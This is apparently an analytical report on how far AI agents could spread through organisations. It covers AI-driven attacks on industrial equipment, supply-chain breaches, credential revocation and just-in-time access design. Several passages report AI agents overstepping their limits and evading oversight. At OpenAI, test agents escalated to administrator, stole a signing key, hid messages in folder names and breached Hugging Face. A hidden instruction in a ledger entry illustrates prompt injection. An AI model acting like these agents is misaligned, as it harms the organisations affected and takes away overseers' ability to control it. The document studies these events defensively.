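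The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested the models against real industrial equipment in a Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory, with controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm in separate network zones. According to Help Net Security, the models met all eight attack objectives. In one run, they got through the outer defenses and started work in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. One SCADA gateway already had authenticated sessions with 14 devices, so a model that controlled the gateway could have sent commands to all of them and, as the model noted, made the operators' screens show false information.

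The models worked with little help, but a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models and blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often got around these obstacles, mostly by using the devices' own protocols and default passwords.

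There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intruder who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government bodies, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Claude identified a platform connected to the utility's machinery as a likely target and looked for a way in from the office network. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised any operational system.

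### Have people given AI agents control of machinery?

Specialized AI systems have controlled physical machinery for years. In 2018, Google let a system from its sister company DeepMind directly adjust the cooling in some Google data centers. The local control system checked each proposed action against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. These systems control a few settings and don't search files or use credentials they find.

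General-purpose agents seem to be at an earlier stage. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, published by the industrial security company Insane Cyber, describes a frontier model that used data from a real site to produce a first draft of an investigation in ten minutes, compared with an estimated 120 hours for the company's best analysts. The model analyzed the site but did not operate it. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform where US utilities can test a model for weaknesses before they build it into critical systems. There doesn't seem to be a public example of a utility letting a general-purpose agent command pumps or breakers on its own.

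A company could give an agent access to physical machinery without meaning to. An agent that manages the office's virtual machines has some control over the plant if the same hosts run the plant's data historian or SCADA server. An agent that handles support for a pump manufacturer might have access to the manufacturer's remote connections to its customers' sites. In both cases, the written grant might not mention machinery.

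### Expertise, local differences and manual operation

The strongest skeptical argument about machinery is that an attacker can reach a controller without knowing what to do with it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, quoted by Help Net Security, call many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The attacks that do reach machinery differ mainly in how well the attacker understood it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, predicted that machine learning would make skilled attackers better but would not improve unskilled ones.

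Booz Allen's result weakens that expectation, because the models did in one run what used to take several specialists days. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* covers a related test by the security company Frenos. Three commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems about nine times in ten. But Frenos supplied the information they worked from, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have.

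The expertise an attacker needs also depends on the aim. Sending a stop command takes little, and the Polish intruder had enough after a week. Destroying equipment takes more, because its protections must also fail. Running a waterworks for months while keeping the water drinkable would take detailed knowledge of that plant's chemistry and quirks. Neither test covered that kind of sustained operation.

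Ordinary differences between sites can defeat an attacker. The Polish intruder failed to connect to some motor drives because their administration pages were on a different port from the one the intruder tried. Such differences protect a plant only as long as the attacker doesn't try again. In Booz Allen's tests, a model that had edited the wrong version of an operator's screen identified and corrected its mistake.

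Manual operation has repeatedly restored service, but it depends on having enough trained people nearby. Colonial ran one section by hand, but only while local supplies lasted. In the SANS survey, 66% of organizations had backup or failover procedures for their industrial systems, but only a third tested or simulated recovery, and 16% said they never formally tested their plans.

An attacker can stop a physical service from the office side, which may not require any of this expertise. Colonial shut down its own pipeline, and Stryker's manufacturing took weeks to recover after its office devices were wiped. An agent that gained control of a company's sign-in system could cause a similar stoppage without any knowledge of industrial controllers.

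But in such a stoppage the operator still controls the machinery and can restart it once staff have checked the control systems or found a way to work without the office systems. An intruder with access only to the office systems could hold up fuel deliveries for several days, but could not choose which towns received fuel.

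## Does access inside one organization open others?

The intruder who stopped the smaller Polish heating plant started at a wind farm and reached the plant over a mobile network that served both sites. The skeptic assumes that access inside one organization does not open the systems of another. A shared mobile network is an unusual exception, but most companies are connected to outsiders in several ordinary ways.

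### How organizations connect

Suppose one of the hotels pays an outside firm, known as a managed service provider, to look after its computers. The firm has a console that can install programs on all its clients' machines, including the hotel's. The hotel's software suppliers send it automatic updates. Its sales team has linked a chat tool to the customer database, so the chat company holds a token that can read the database. The hotel's email runs on a platform that Microsoft operates for many customers, each with its own tenant.

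An intruder who fully controls a supplier can reach everything the supplier can open at every customer. The extent of this access depends on the number of customers and the supplier's permissions at each one. The service provider's console might control every computer the hotel owns, while the chat company's token might only allow reading one database.

### Three attacks through suppliers

SolarWinds sells Orion, software for managing networks. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the intruders added the code during the automated process that builds the program. They did not change the stored source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

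Kaseya sells VSA, which many service providers use to manage their clients' computers. On July 2, 2021, criminals exploited unknown flaws in VSA to get past its sign-in. According to an incident report quoted by TechTarget, they then used the product's standard functions to install ransomware on clients' machines.

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these accounts between August 8 and 18, 2025.

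| Attack | Organizations potentially exposed | Organizations known to be compromised |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 that could have received the altered update | Fewer than 100, by SolarWinds' estimate |
| Kaseya, 2021 | More than 35,000 direct customers and the 800,000 to 1 million businesses they managed | About 50 direct customers and 800 to 1,500 of the businesses |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | More than 700, by a Google analyst's count | No published count of companies the thieves got further into |

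By the companies' own estimates, the compromised share was below 0.6% at SolarWinds and roughly 0.1% to 0.2% at Kaseya. For the SolarWinds campaign, Bing (2021), in the Reuters article *White House cyber adviser says it will take several months to investigate*, gives a slightly higher official count of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. That count may include victims reached by means other than the altered updates, which GAO says were only one of the intruders' techniques.

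The Kaseya (2021) figures date from three days after the attack, and The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reports that outside experts thought they were too low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a German news agency report that one IT company had several thousand compromised customers, which is inconsistent with a total of 1,500. But even 10,000 victims would be about 1% of the businesses that Kaseya's customers managed.

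### Why so few of the exposed were compromised

Three things reduced the number of SolarWinds victims. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, so the hidden code could not contact the intruders. The intruders then ignored most of the rest. SolarWinds' analysis of internet records suggests that only a very small proportion of the servers that could go online contacted the intruders' control server.

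GAO writes that the victims were customers of high intelligence value. The code waited about two weeks, then sent back information that the intruders used to decide whether to go further. Microsoft estimated in January 2021 that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, then worked by hand inside the chosen networks. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reports that they had complete access to files and email there. The intruders' selection of victims and the manual work involved, neither of which is a defense, therefore probably explain much of the gap between 18,000 and 100.

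The Kaseya attackers wanted ransoms, so they had less reason to be selective. Kaseya says it limited the attack by shutting down access to VSA within an hour of the first warning. It also found no evidence that the attack reached customers using the cloud version of VSA, so many of its customers may never have been exposed.

Once the attackers controlled a service provider's VSA server, however, they could reach that provider's clients. The 50 breached customers led to 800 to 1,500 more victims, an average of 16 to 30 each. About 70% of the breached customers were service providers, according to Dark Reading's *Kaseya Releases Security Patch as Companies Continue to Recover*, so the average per provider was about 23 to 43. One provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300 clients affected. Virginia Tech, which ran VSA but has no clients, lost about 600 of its own systems.

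Access to each breached provider led to access to dozens of its clients, but there are no reports of the attack spreading from those clients to other organizations.

In the Salesloft Drift breach, the intruder also used stolen tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts, all of which users had specifically linked to Drift. The tokens could not open any other Workspace account at the same company, as someone who doubts that narrow access adds up to broad control would predict.

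The intruder searched the copied Salesforce data for passwords, cloud keys and other tokens, and Austin Larsen and colleagues think finding these was the main purpose of the theft. A company that gave Drift access only to its sales records could also have exposed its cloud servers if an employee had ever pasted a key into a support case. CyberScoop quotes Larsen's estimate that over 700 organizations may have been affected. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that a software tool automated the theft at each one, which helps explain how the intruder covered so many in ten days.

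### What keeps tenants apart

Customers of a shared platform often use the same machines and are separated by software. Each request carries a token, and the platform should check that the signature is genuine, that the signer is allowed to vouch for this kind of account, and that the user belongs to the customer organization whose data is requested. At Hugging Face, the agents passed the signature check because they had stolen the real signing key. Two failures at Microsoft could have allowed far more access.

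In 2023, a group that investigators tie to the Chinese government used a Microsoft signing key to forge tokens for email accounts. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it work for business accounts too. The group could have opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

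It actually opened mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. As with SolarWinds, they were spies who picked their targets.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. The department had written its own alert, which used a log available only to Microsoft customers with a premium license. The alert went off in June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated the key eight days after the department called. Most victims could not have discovered the forgery on their own, because only Microsoft had the information to identify them.

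At the time of the Board's report, Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key. It suspected a connection to a 2021 intrusion but had produced no specific evidence of one. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given one of Affirmed's engineers corporate credentials, and it believed the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. An acquisition can therefore expose the buyer to a compromise that began at the company it bought.

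The second failure was a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), a post by the researcher who found it, explains that Microsoft's own services use special tokens to act for users when they communicate with each other. An older Entra interface did not properly check which tenant such a token came from. The researcher could therefore use a token from a test tenant to impersonate anyone in another tenant, including a Global Administrator.

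The researcher believes the flaw could have given an attacker control of every Entra tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. No customer security setting would have blocked it. Reading a tenant's directory left no trace in the customer's logs, and changes would have looked like a real administrator's.

Guest accounts, which companies give to outside consultants and partners, would have let an intruder using the flaw spread faster, because the guests in one tenant could have been used to find a way into their home tenants. The researcher estimates that gathering the information needed to compromise most tenants worldwide would have taken minutes. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been one of the first compromised, because its consultants are often guests at customers, and most major service providers could have been reached from it in one more step. In the earlier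 calculation, *m* between organizations would have been well above 1. The researcher tested only the separate steps, in test tenants, so the estimate of speed is untested. Without the flaw, a guest account gives its holder only the access the host company allows.

Nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack, and Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers can look for suspicious changes, but they cannot check whether somebody read their directories. The researcher reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers three days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and lists only a proof of concept.

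Failures this large seem rare. But outsiders found both, a customer in one case and a researcher in the other, so there could be similar flaws that nobody has found or reported.

### An agent at a supplier and an agent at a customer

The hotel agent works for a supplier, the booking company. Its scope is one hotel's invoices, but the company's administrators can open the records of all ten thousand hotels. If the agent obtained an administrator's account, as with the password in an old ticket, it could open them too. This wouldn't require a flaw in tenant isolation, which separates the hotels from one another but has to let the booking company's own staff work across all of them.

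Now suppose one of the hotels employs the agent, with the same permission to read that hotel's invoices. Even if the agent took over everything the hotel owns, the booking service would still treat it as that one hotel. To get into other hotels, it would need a flaw like the one in Entra, a credential in the hotel's files for another organization, or a person elsewhere who trusted a message from the hotel's account. Access to a customer can also lead to access to its supplier, as when agents working with an American company's data got into its Indian IT contractor.

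In a 2021 case, the SolarWinds intruders put malware on the device of a human customer support agent at Microsoft, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers breach Microsoft support agent to target customers*. They obtained basic account information about a small number of customers and used some of it in targeted attacks. Microsoft said that the wider campaign was mostly unsuccessful and that it knew of three compromised customers. The support agent's limited access gave the intruders information about other organizations but no direct control over them.

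The claim that an agent can affect "one tenant only" therefore holds for an agent at an ordinary customer that runs no one else's systems and keeps no credentials for them. The remaining risk is a serious flaw in the shared platform that the company running it has not yet discovered.

An agent at a supplier is confined to one customer only if nothing it can actually reach works for another. That requires a separate credential for each customer and a credential store the agent can't get into. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* advised service providers not to share access across client networks. It also advised clients to keep their providers' accounts out of administrator groups, limit them to the systems the provider manages, and disable them when not in use. A client that follows this advice has some protection even if its provider makes a mistake.

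The claim is unsound for an agent that can change a supplier's update process, operate its management console, or read its stored tokens or signing keys. Access of these kinds let intruders reach many organizations in the SolarWinds, Kaseya and Salesloft attacks. A supplier might describe the agent's job as narrow, such as fixing failed software builds, but the agent's mistakes could affect every customer.

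The Drift theft also bears on the skeptic's example of a thousand firms that each hire a support agent built on the same model. Hundreds of firms had each given Drift, an AI chat product, limited access to their own records. Each firm granted its permissions separately, but the thief could collect them together because one supplier held the tokens. A shared model would not have this effect by itself. If the thousand firms bought their agents from a thousand suppliers that each kept their own tokens, no single theft could collect them all.

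### Was this access too shallow and too brief to matter?

A skeptic can still point out that the widest access was shallow, that somebody noticed it, and that the companies closed it. None of these intruders had deep control of thousands of organizations at once.

Entering more organizations also makes an intruder easier to catch, because one alert victim can expose the whole operation. If each compromised organization has a one in a thousand chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 victims and nearly 100% with 18,000. The State Department's single alert ended the access to all 22 organizations. An intruder that wants to stay hidden, whether a person or an AI agent, therefore has a reason to ignore most of the organizations it could enter.

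The SolarWinds intruders may also have stopped at about 100 victims because they had too few people to do the work by hand. If so, a large number of AI agents could have worked through many more. According to GAO, the intruders' aim was espionage, but they could have carried out far more destructive operations with the access they had. An attacker that planned to act everywhere at once would need to stay unnoticed only until it acted.

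Detection was also slow in some cases. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters in December 2020 that the SolarWinds intruders had spied unnoticed for almost nine months. Known cases may also make detection look better than it is, because they exclude intrusions that nobody noticed.

The skeptic's point about closure is strongest for platforms that one company runs. Microsoft could invalidate one key or correct one service for every customer. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens two days after the last known theft. In each case, the companies still controlled the systems they needed for the fix.

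Software that customers install on their own machines has no such central switch. The US government had to order its agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion systems, and GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access at agencies and companies. GAO also describes a separate 2021 attack on Exchange email servers that organizations ran themselves, with about 400,000 customers at risk. The attackers installed their own remote-access programs on the servers they entered, and those programs kept working after the owners installed Microsoft's fix.

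## How fast and how fully can access be taken back?

Intruders often have several ways back in by the time anyone notices them, as the attackers on the Exchange servers did, and an organization has to close all of them to regain control of its systems. The skeptic's premise that an organization can withdraw any grant applies only to access it knows it gave.

### What an organization has to undo

Suppose an intruder has been using Maria's account at the booking company for a week. Resetting her password takes a minute, but by then the intruder may also have an open session, a key copied from her files and a separate account. Staff have to shut off each of these in a different way.

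| What the intruder has | How staff end it | How long that can take |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Reset it | Minutes, though sessions already open may continue |
| A long-lived key | Cancel it at the service that issued it, and give a new one to every program that used it | Minutes to cancel; days or weeks to find and update the programs |
| A session or token | Cancel it at the issuer or wait for it to expire | Seconds if services check with the issuer each time; otherwise until it expires |
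| An account the intruder created | Find it and delete it | Minutes once somebody finds it |
| A signing key | Replace it and make every system stop trusting the old one | Hours or more, and genuine users have to sign in again |

GitHub, where developers store and share code, warns that a leaked key stays in a project's history after someone deletes the file containing it from the current version, so the owner has to revoke and replace the key.

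Expiry times also vary widely. Maria's sign-in statement lasts an hour, but OpenAI reports that in July its agents obtained one-year tokens from an internal server. If an intruder has a signing key, staff have to replace the key before cancelling tokens, because otherwise the intruder can forge new tokens as fast as staff cancel the old ones.

Resetting passwords does not lock out an intruder who can log in without a password. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of breaches investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that exploit badly configured certificate services in Windows networks to create administrator accounts that keep working after the company changes its passwords.

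### Exposure time

The total time an intruder has access is

exposure time = detection + decision + execution + life of anything missed

Detection is the time from when the intruder gets in until somebody notices. Decision is the time people then take to order an end to the access, and execution is the time they take to carry out the order. The last term is how much longer an overlooked credential or account keeps working. Short-lived credentials reduce it because they expire even if nobody remembers them.

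### OpenAI's package server

Before they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a server inside OpenAI. The server ran Artifactory, which supplies software packages, and many test agents shared one credential for it. On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how the server renewed tokens to turn this credential into an administrator's. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, and they later installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

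A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and get into the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and the add-ons, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this clean-up to July 4, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the company's written log dates only the outage to that day.

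A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI had stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential and had blocked the vulnerable functions. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the server failed that day. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI put agents back to work on the same kind of task with the same software, and they found another way out that didn't depend on a credential OpenAI had forgotten to cancel. Some ran on a model that had trained while the first message board was in use, and they soon made a new board by writing messages in the names of folders. Canceling a credential doesn't remove what a model learned while it had access, and OpenAI thinks that similar behavior during training probably made the idea more obvious to these agents.

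On July 13, agents used another previously unknown flaw to run code on the server and steal the key the server used to sign tokens. They forged an administrator's token, which the server accepted. They also left the stolen key, the means to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without signing in.

On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found these files during a separate test and made themselves administrators. OpenAI points out that the agents could make a new credential whenever they needed one, so they didn't have to keep a program hidden on the server. Stopping the agents that stole the key would not have prevented this, because any agent that found the files could use them.

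The table applies the formula to both episodes, using the times in OpenAI's log.

| | Administrator access gained June 26 | Signing key stolen July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At most 28 hours | Just over six days |
| Decision | About eight days | Five and a half hours |
| Execution | Several hours | About seven hours |

In the first episode, the decision took most of the time. In late May, about 40 days before the first clean-up, an internal team had also seen agents using the message board and getting online without permission.

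In the second episode, OpenAI took its first step to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the package server's master key and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also took full control of the machine the server ran on.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised systems and later removed the package server from that research environment. Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them when responders contacted it.

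Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the family of research models by July 23, but it found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. It missed that version for six days even though it owned the machines and had good reason to be thorough.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff of worrying behavior within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June 27 alert also came in time, and the people who investigated it let the test continue.

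### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

In October 2023, an intruder broke into the customer support system of Okta, the identity provider. Cloudflare, an Okta customer that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reports that the intruder took a session token from an employee's support ticket and used it to enter Cloudflare's systems on October 18. Cloudflare noticed more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. According to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, Okta says it gave customers guidance on October 19 about rotating their credentials (replacing them and canceling the old ones).

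Cloudflare meant to rotate all the leaked credentials, which numbered in the thousands. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed four because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

The intruder, probably working for a government, began trying the stolen credentials on November 14 and used two of them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. On November 16 the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a backup in case staff disabled the stolen one. On November 22 the intruder installed a remote-control program.

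At 15:58 UTC on November 23, Thanksgiving Day, the intruder added the stolen account to an administrator group, and an automatic alert went off two minutes later. Staff disabled the stolen account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23. They removed the remote-control program at 11:59 the next day.

Detection took nine days from the first probe, and eviction took 20 hours. But by then the intruder had held the missed credentials for more than a month, so most of the exposure came from the last term in the formula.

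An intruder needs only one working credential, so overlooking four out of thousands can be enough to let one in, even though an error rate of at most about 0.2% would be very good for most office tasks. If staff have a one in a thousand chance of overlooking each of 5,000 credentials, independently of the others, the chance that they catch them all is less than 1%.

Cloudflare's other limits on access mostly held. The intruder could not sign in to Okta or Cloudflare's customer dashboard and failed to get into a data center in São Paulo that was not yet in service. Cloudflare found no sign of access to its global network or customer databases. But the intruder viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and gathered 76 of them for download, nearly all about topics like backups, remote access and how the network identifies its users.

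### A rotation that left attackers inside

Trivy is a free tool that developers run automatically to check their software for security flaws. Attackers compromised it in March 2026, and Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that incomplete rotation of credentials after an earlier attack allowed this one.

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and took a privileged token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on March 1 and rotated its credentials, but some old ones remained valid. On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code, so developers who thought they were running an old, trusted version ran the malicious code instead. The team contained this within about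 three hours. Three days later the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

The security company Mondoo gives a possible explanation for how the attackers kept their access. The team rotated credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once, so an attacker with one valid token could have used it to read the new credentials as staff issued them. An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, treats the staggered rotation as the established cause. Aqua confirms only that some credentials stayed valid, so the theft of new ones remains unproven.

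The safer order is to cut off everything first and issue new credentials afterwards. Automated work then stops until staff have reconnected each program.

The malicious versions of Trivy collected passwords, cloud keys and tokens from the machines they ran on, so Aqua told users to replace every secret those machines could read. Each organization using Trivy could then make the same mistake as Trivy's team.

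### How long leaked credentials keep working

Owners are sometimes slow to revoke access even when they know what leaked. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA had kept the agency's cloud keys and passwords in a public GitHub repository created the previous November. The repository came down soon after CISA heard about it, but a researcher found that the cloud keys worked for another 48 hours. Another key from the same leak, which allowed changes to code, still worked two days after the news broke (Ayrey, *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*). CISA later concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments (KrebsOnSecurity, *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak*, 2026).

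Many owners never cancel their leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2026, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Most canceling therefore seems to happen in the first year.

GitGuardian had also tested the 2022 group of secrets a year earlier, when nearly 70% still worked. Owners canceled only about one in eleven of those over the next year. If that pace continued, half of the remaining secrets would still work in seven or eight years.

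These figures cover secrets in public code, many of which may come from abandoned projects and give access to nothing important. They also exclude secrets that GitGuardian can't test automatically, which make up 46% of those it considers critical. A large company with a security team probably does better.

Verizon's annual breach report gives a shorter estimate. According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), the median time to fix a secret leaked on GitHub was 94 days. GitGuardian reproduces the underlying chart, which covers 141 cases. The chart shows how many days each fix took, so it probably leaves out secrets that nobody ever fixed. If so, the two findings are compatible, because many owners don't respond and those who do often take about three months.

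### How long intruders go unnoticed

Published detection times vary more than tenfold. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. One hidden program, which intruders install on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders who hide in such equipment.

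Organizations in IBM's 2026 study took much longer, averaging 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The study covered 602 breached organizations (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026).

Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up. The mix of cases also differs. Ransomware groups announce themselves when they demand payment, which shortens the median for any sample with many ransomware cases.

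Even the shorter figure, fourteen days, is about 26 times as long as the less than 13 hours that agents needed to gain administrative access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. An agent that moved through a company at that speed would often finish before anyone noticed, so responders would have to remove it from everything it could reach, not just where it got in.

Long detection times also make the clean-up less complete. Kutscher notes that many organizations delete logs after 90 days. If an intruder got in 400 days ago, staff can no longer see how, or which accounts the intruder created in the first ten months, so they can't be sure what to revoke.

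### The cost of cutting access

Organizations also delay revocation because they need the system the intruder is using. GitGuardian says the secrets survive because teams fear causing an outage if they replace a credential that some forgotten program depends on.

After its leak, CISA took its entire development environment offline and reset the credentials, according to ASIS International. Cloudflare's clean-up was larger, although as far as anyone could tell the intruder had reached only a wiki, a bug tracker and some source code. After evicting the intruder, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the equipment from the São Paulo data center back to the manufacturers, and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong. The project was the company's highest priority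 for over a month.

A responder who sees an ambiguous alert has to weigh such costs. If *C* is the cost of stopping the system, *L* the loss from letting a real intrusion continue, and *p* the chance that the alert is real, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose stopping the booking company's agents for a day would cost $50,000 and ignoring a real intrusion would cost $5 million. Responders should then stop the agents if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1%. If the agents later take over most of the company's work, so that a day without them costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and responders would be right to ignore many alerts they would once have acted on.

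Access can become persistent this way without any resistance from the agent. The company could still revoke it, but each month of dependence makes doing so more expensive. Having staff who can do the work by hand, or a second supplier, lowers *C*. Practicing revocation also lowers it, and GitGuardian lists testing credential rotation before an incident among the lessons of the CISA leak.

### Do intruders get evicted in the end?

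Organizations usually do take access back, at least in the cases that become public. Cloudflare's intruder was gone within a day of the first alert, and the agents lost their access at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Aqua's April 1 update describes no further break-in at Trivy after March 22. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Trivy each needed two or more attempts, but they could keep trying because they still controlled their own accounts and machines.

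Some attackers now try to prevent recovery. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups increasingly attack backups, sign-in systems and the software that runs virtual machines, leaving victims to pay or rebuild. Rebuilding still removes the intruder, but it can take weeks. Public cases also overstate how often eviction works, because intruders who are still inside usually go unreported.

An organization that shuts out its own agents has a reason to let them back in, which Cloudflare never had with its human intruder. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after the first clean-up because it needed the results, and a company that relies on agents would be under similar pressure to switch them back on before it fully understood what had happened.

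Outside specialists helped with the clean-up in all three cases. CrowdStrike assisted Cloudflare and OpenAI, and Aqua hired the incident-response firm Sygnia. Such firms can help a few victims at once, but they would have to turn most away if hundreds of organizations needed them in the same week.

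## How much can least-privilege and just-in-time access prevent?

If the four credentials that Cloudflare missed had expired automatically, nobody would have needed to find them. With just-in-time access, a system issues all access when a task needs it and ends it when the task ends. Combined with least privilege, this also limits how much access an agent has at any moment.

### Why organizations settled for roles

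Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Following it literally would mean giving Maria access to one supplier's invoices in the morning and removing it at lunch. Most companies instead grant access by role, so she has access to everything an accountant might need in a year. Noyan (2026) explains in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that changing a person's access for every task took too much time and coordination.

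As a result, people and programs hold a lot of access they never use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. A busy accountant probably ignores the permissions she doesn't need, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try them.

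Noyan argues that agents make the original principle of least privilege practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second, without an administrator.

### One task from start to finish

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by Cloudflare, describes a finance agent that each night collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel.

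1. The scheduler starts the job, and an access engine looks up a template that somebody approved in advance. The template lists the processor's report, the two ledgers, a way to contact the processor's support desk and one kind of message to the channel.
2. The engine keeps only the items that both the agent service and whoever started the task may use, then applies the data owners' rules. The result is a ceiling on the agent's access, which lasts ten minutes and cannot rise.
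3. A broker issues a credential that works only within the ceiling and expires with the task. It works only together with a key that the harness holds and the model never sees, so a thief who copies just the credential can't use it.
4. The harness checks every request against the ceiling. Separately, the network blocks connections to any destination the task doesn't need.
5. When the processor's report arrives, the harness holds it back until the system has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet, because it can remove permissions during a task but never restore them.
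6. The credential expires, and a log of the requests remains.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a ledger entry telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent could contact support when the task began, but it no longer can by the time it reads the entry. It can now output only a summary made up of a status and some totals, with no free text.

This design would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if a checkpoint had inspected the command. That agent sent its command straight to Railway, and a task in the staging environment may well have needed a connection there. Network controls can usually identify a connection's destination but not what the request would do. Silverlock acknowledges that data could leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through an output format that is too loose. The proposal includes no measurements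 from real use, and Cloudflare sells network security.

### Whose permissions count?

The access engine's calculation in the second step is a form of compound identity, in which a request carries the identities of both the user and the agent, along with the circumstances of the task. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, use the same idea for agents that work on Microsoft's cloud network:

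allowed access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the context permits

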